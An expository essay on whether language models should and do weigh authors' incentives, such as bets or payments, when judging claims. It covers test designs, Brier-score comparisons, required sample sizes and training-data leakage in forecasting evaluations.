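Suppose an author spends *s* dollars on contracts at a price of *m*, and privately believes that the event has probability *p*. She gets s/m contracts, each worth *p* dollars to her on average, so

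expected loss = s(1 − p/m)

Say a newsletter writer tells her readers that a drug will win approval, though she privately thinks the chance is 30%. A contract that pays $1 if the drug is approved costs 40 cents. She buys $500 worth and announces the bet. Her 1,250 contracts have an expected value of $375, so she expects to lose $125. If assistants then trust her more and send her 100 extra subscribers worth $5 each, she gains $500 and expects to come out $375 ahead.

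The bet stops paying at a stake of $2,000, where her expected loss reaches $500. Smaller bets are worth making whether or not she believes the claim, but only someone who thinks approval is more likely than she does would bet more. A writer who puts the chance at 60% expects to make $1,000 on a $2,000 bet, so large bets can separate sincere authors from insincere ones. But an assistant would have to know the size of the bet, the odds and how much the author gains from extra readers.

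If the author privately agrees with the market, she expects to lose only the fees, even on a large bet. She could also cancel most of her risk by quietly betting against approval on another exchange.

Mentioning a bet also becomes a weaker sign of honesty as authors learn that it works. Suppose 20% of honest authors mention a bet, but only 2% of those trying to persuade do. A mention then multiplies the odds that an author is honest by ten. If the 2% rises to 40%, a mention halves the odds instead, but an assistant trained on old web pages would still treat it as a good sign. An assistant should therefore give no extra weight to a bet it can't verify, and should consider whether a verified bet would have been worth making as an advertisement.

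### A test with four versions of one sentence

To find out whether a model uses incentives, researchers can keep a claim's text fixed and change one sentence about its author. Suppose a consultant writes that a closed port will reopen by 1 March, and a model that reads her report with each of these sentences gives the following (invented) probabilities:

| Her position | Sentence | Model's answer | Log-odds |
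|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | She receives a fixed fee of $10,000 whatever she forecasts. | 50% | 0.00 |
| Stake in accuracy | She forfeits $10,000 if the port is still closed on 1 March. | 60% | 0.41 |
| Interest in persuading | She receives $10,000 if investors buy the port's bonds this week. | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both | She receives $10,000 if investors buy the port's bonds this week, but forfeits $10,000 if the port is still closed on 1 March. | 48% | −0.08 |

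Log-odds are a good scale for these changes. Guo and colleagues found that a suggestion shifted the model's log-odds by about the same amount on average for original answers anywhere between 10% and 90%. The stake in accuracy raises the log-odds by 0.41 when the consultant has no interest in persuading and by 0.33 when she has one, an average of 0.37. The interest in persuading lowers them by 0.45 on average.

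The "both" condition also allows a more demanding test. A forecaster's slant depends on the ratio between her two incentives, so multiplying both amounts by ten should leave it unchanged. Multiplying only the bond payment by ten should make the model give her forecast less weight. A model that only reacts to large sums would probably fail one of these checks.

Several controls rule out other explanations:

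- a sentence about fame, such as "She appears on national television every week";
- a sentence about an irrelevant incentive, such as "She receives $10,000 if she finishes a marathon by 1 March";
- a version in which the consultant says the port will *not* reopen, so that distrusting her should raise the probability instead of lowering it;
- a version that puts the sentence in the middle of a long report, because models may ignore motives that they notice in a short scenario.

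The marathon should barely change the model's answers. Fame is less clear-cut, since famous sources may know more, but a model whose answers change more with television than with $10,000 has probably learned to weigh prestige. Researchers need to repeat each question because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model answers "yes" about half the time, 200 runs estimate that share with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so detecting small changes takes more runs or a model that states probabilities.

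When researchers can calculate how much a source should matter, they can compare the model's response with the correct one. Guo and colleagues described a source that gives the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of three wrong answers at random. Its suggestion should change the log-odds by log[3r/(1 − r)], which is zero when *r* is 25%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore have increased the shift by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, so both models moved in the right direction but far too little. Researchers have no such formula for a $10,000 forfeit, because nobody has measured how much more accurate a consultant becomes when she faces one.

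### Whether the weights improve accuracy

A model that reacts in the right direction can still do worse than one that ignores incentives. Suppose half of all claims come from paid authors, who are right 60% of the time, and half from independent authors, who are right 70% of the time. A model could treat them in three ways:

| Policy | Probability for paid authors' claims | Probability for independent authors' claims | Brier score |
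|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores incentives | 65% | 65% | 0.2275 |
| Overreacts | 40% | 90% | 0.2650 |
| Reacts correctly | 60% | 70% | 0.2250 |

The model that overreacts would easily pass the four-condition test. The potential gain may also be small, since even the perfect reaction in this example improves the score by only 0.0025.

Researchers therefore need real questions with known outcomes and sources that disagreed about them. The model should forecast each question with equal weights, with weights based on track records alone, and with weights based on both track records and incentives. If the forecasts that use incentives beat the equal-weight forecasts but not those based on track records alone, incentives added nothing to the track records, and the third premise fails for those questions. Researchers should report the comparison separately for sources with short records, where incentives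 are most likely to help.

Equal weights can be very easy to beat, so the test should also include a constant forecast. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined the forecasts of 15 language models on 94 questions from Manifold. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, and weights learned from earlier questions cut that to 0.241. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the plain average did worse than that and the learned weights did barely better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a constant forecast equal to the share of events in the sample that happened, which can score well if most answers are "no".

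Douven's weights also depended little on each model's accuracy. Models whose errors differed from the others' got higher weights, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. The best weights for sources may therefore not match a ranking of those sources by honesty.

### How many questions the test needs

Both policies answer the same questions, so researchers can subtract one squared error from the other on each question and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of SD, the average over *n* independent questions has a standard error of SD/√n. For a gain to equal two standard errors,

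n = (2 × SD/gain)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test needs at least (0.30/0.01)² = 900 questions for a gain of 0.01 to reach two standard errors. A gain of 0.005 requires 3,600. With 900 questions, a true gain of 0.01 will still measure below 0.01, and so miss the two-standard-error mark, in about half of samples. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 1,800 questions.

A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when the model first got research on smaller, related questions. The extra research improved the score in 94.4% of random resamples of the 500 questions. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 for the per-question difference in score, so the test would have needed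 about 800 questions for the improvement to reach two standard errors.

The standard deviation is smaller when two policies give similar forecasts. In the example with paid and independent authors, it is about 0.05 for the perfect reaction, so detecting the gain of 0.0025 takes about 1,400 questions. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take 14,400.

These figures all assume independent questions. The 856 contracts that Kim and colleagues used came from only 70 earnings calls. If the differences within a call have a correlation of 0.2, the contracts are only as informative as about 260 independent ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model that treats one election result as certain can make overconfident forecasts on dozens of related questions and, if it guessed right, top the ranking. They recommend testing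 models over several separate periods.

### Outcomes the model already knows

Researchers can get 900 answers quickly by asking about past events, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. This leakage also makes incentives look less important. Suppose the model's forecast is the average of the forecast it would make without leakage and the outcome it partly remembers. Changing the sentence about the author then moves its answer by only half as much as it should.

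*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the same blend to show that a half-remembered outcome gives the model three quarters of the improvement in score that full memory would give. If the forecast without leakage was 60% for an event that happened, the blend gives 80%, and the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie tried it on five leading models, using only events too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Four still scored better on the older questions and so failed the check, because models legitimately have more information about the period just before their training data ends. It is better to look for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff date, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier.

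Douven's results suggest how much leakage can matter. On all the original questions, the average of ten large models beat the average of five small ones, whose Brier score was 36% higher. On questions settled after every model's training had ended, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the 15 models to ninth.

Leakage can also come through search. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "wuhan" to results from before December 2018, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology still featured prominently, even though it became famous only later. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a test written in 2025 includes only questions that have been settled. If it asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

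One defence is to let the model search only an archive that ends before the event. *Hindcast* (2026) sets the cutoff at the day before each market closes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that researchers still have to check whether results from such archives match results on live questions.

The sources also need matching dates. A market price from the day before an event reflects news that a commentator writing a month earlier couldn't have had, so a model might conclude that markets are more accurate when they only had newer information. In Douven's study, the average model forecast had a Brier score 2.7 times that of the final market price, but only about twice that of the price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. Bosse and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They did the extra research two days after the original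 research, so some of the extra research's small advantage may have come from newer news.

Asking about future events avoids most of these problems, and it no longer takes years. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 1,499 questions in under a week, all due to be settled within about three months, and an automated resolver settled them with an error rate of about 5%. But those questions don't come with sources, so to test incentives, researchers would still have to find at least two authors for each question who gave conflicting answers on the same date and whose stakes could be established.
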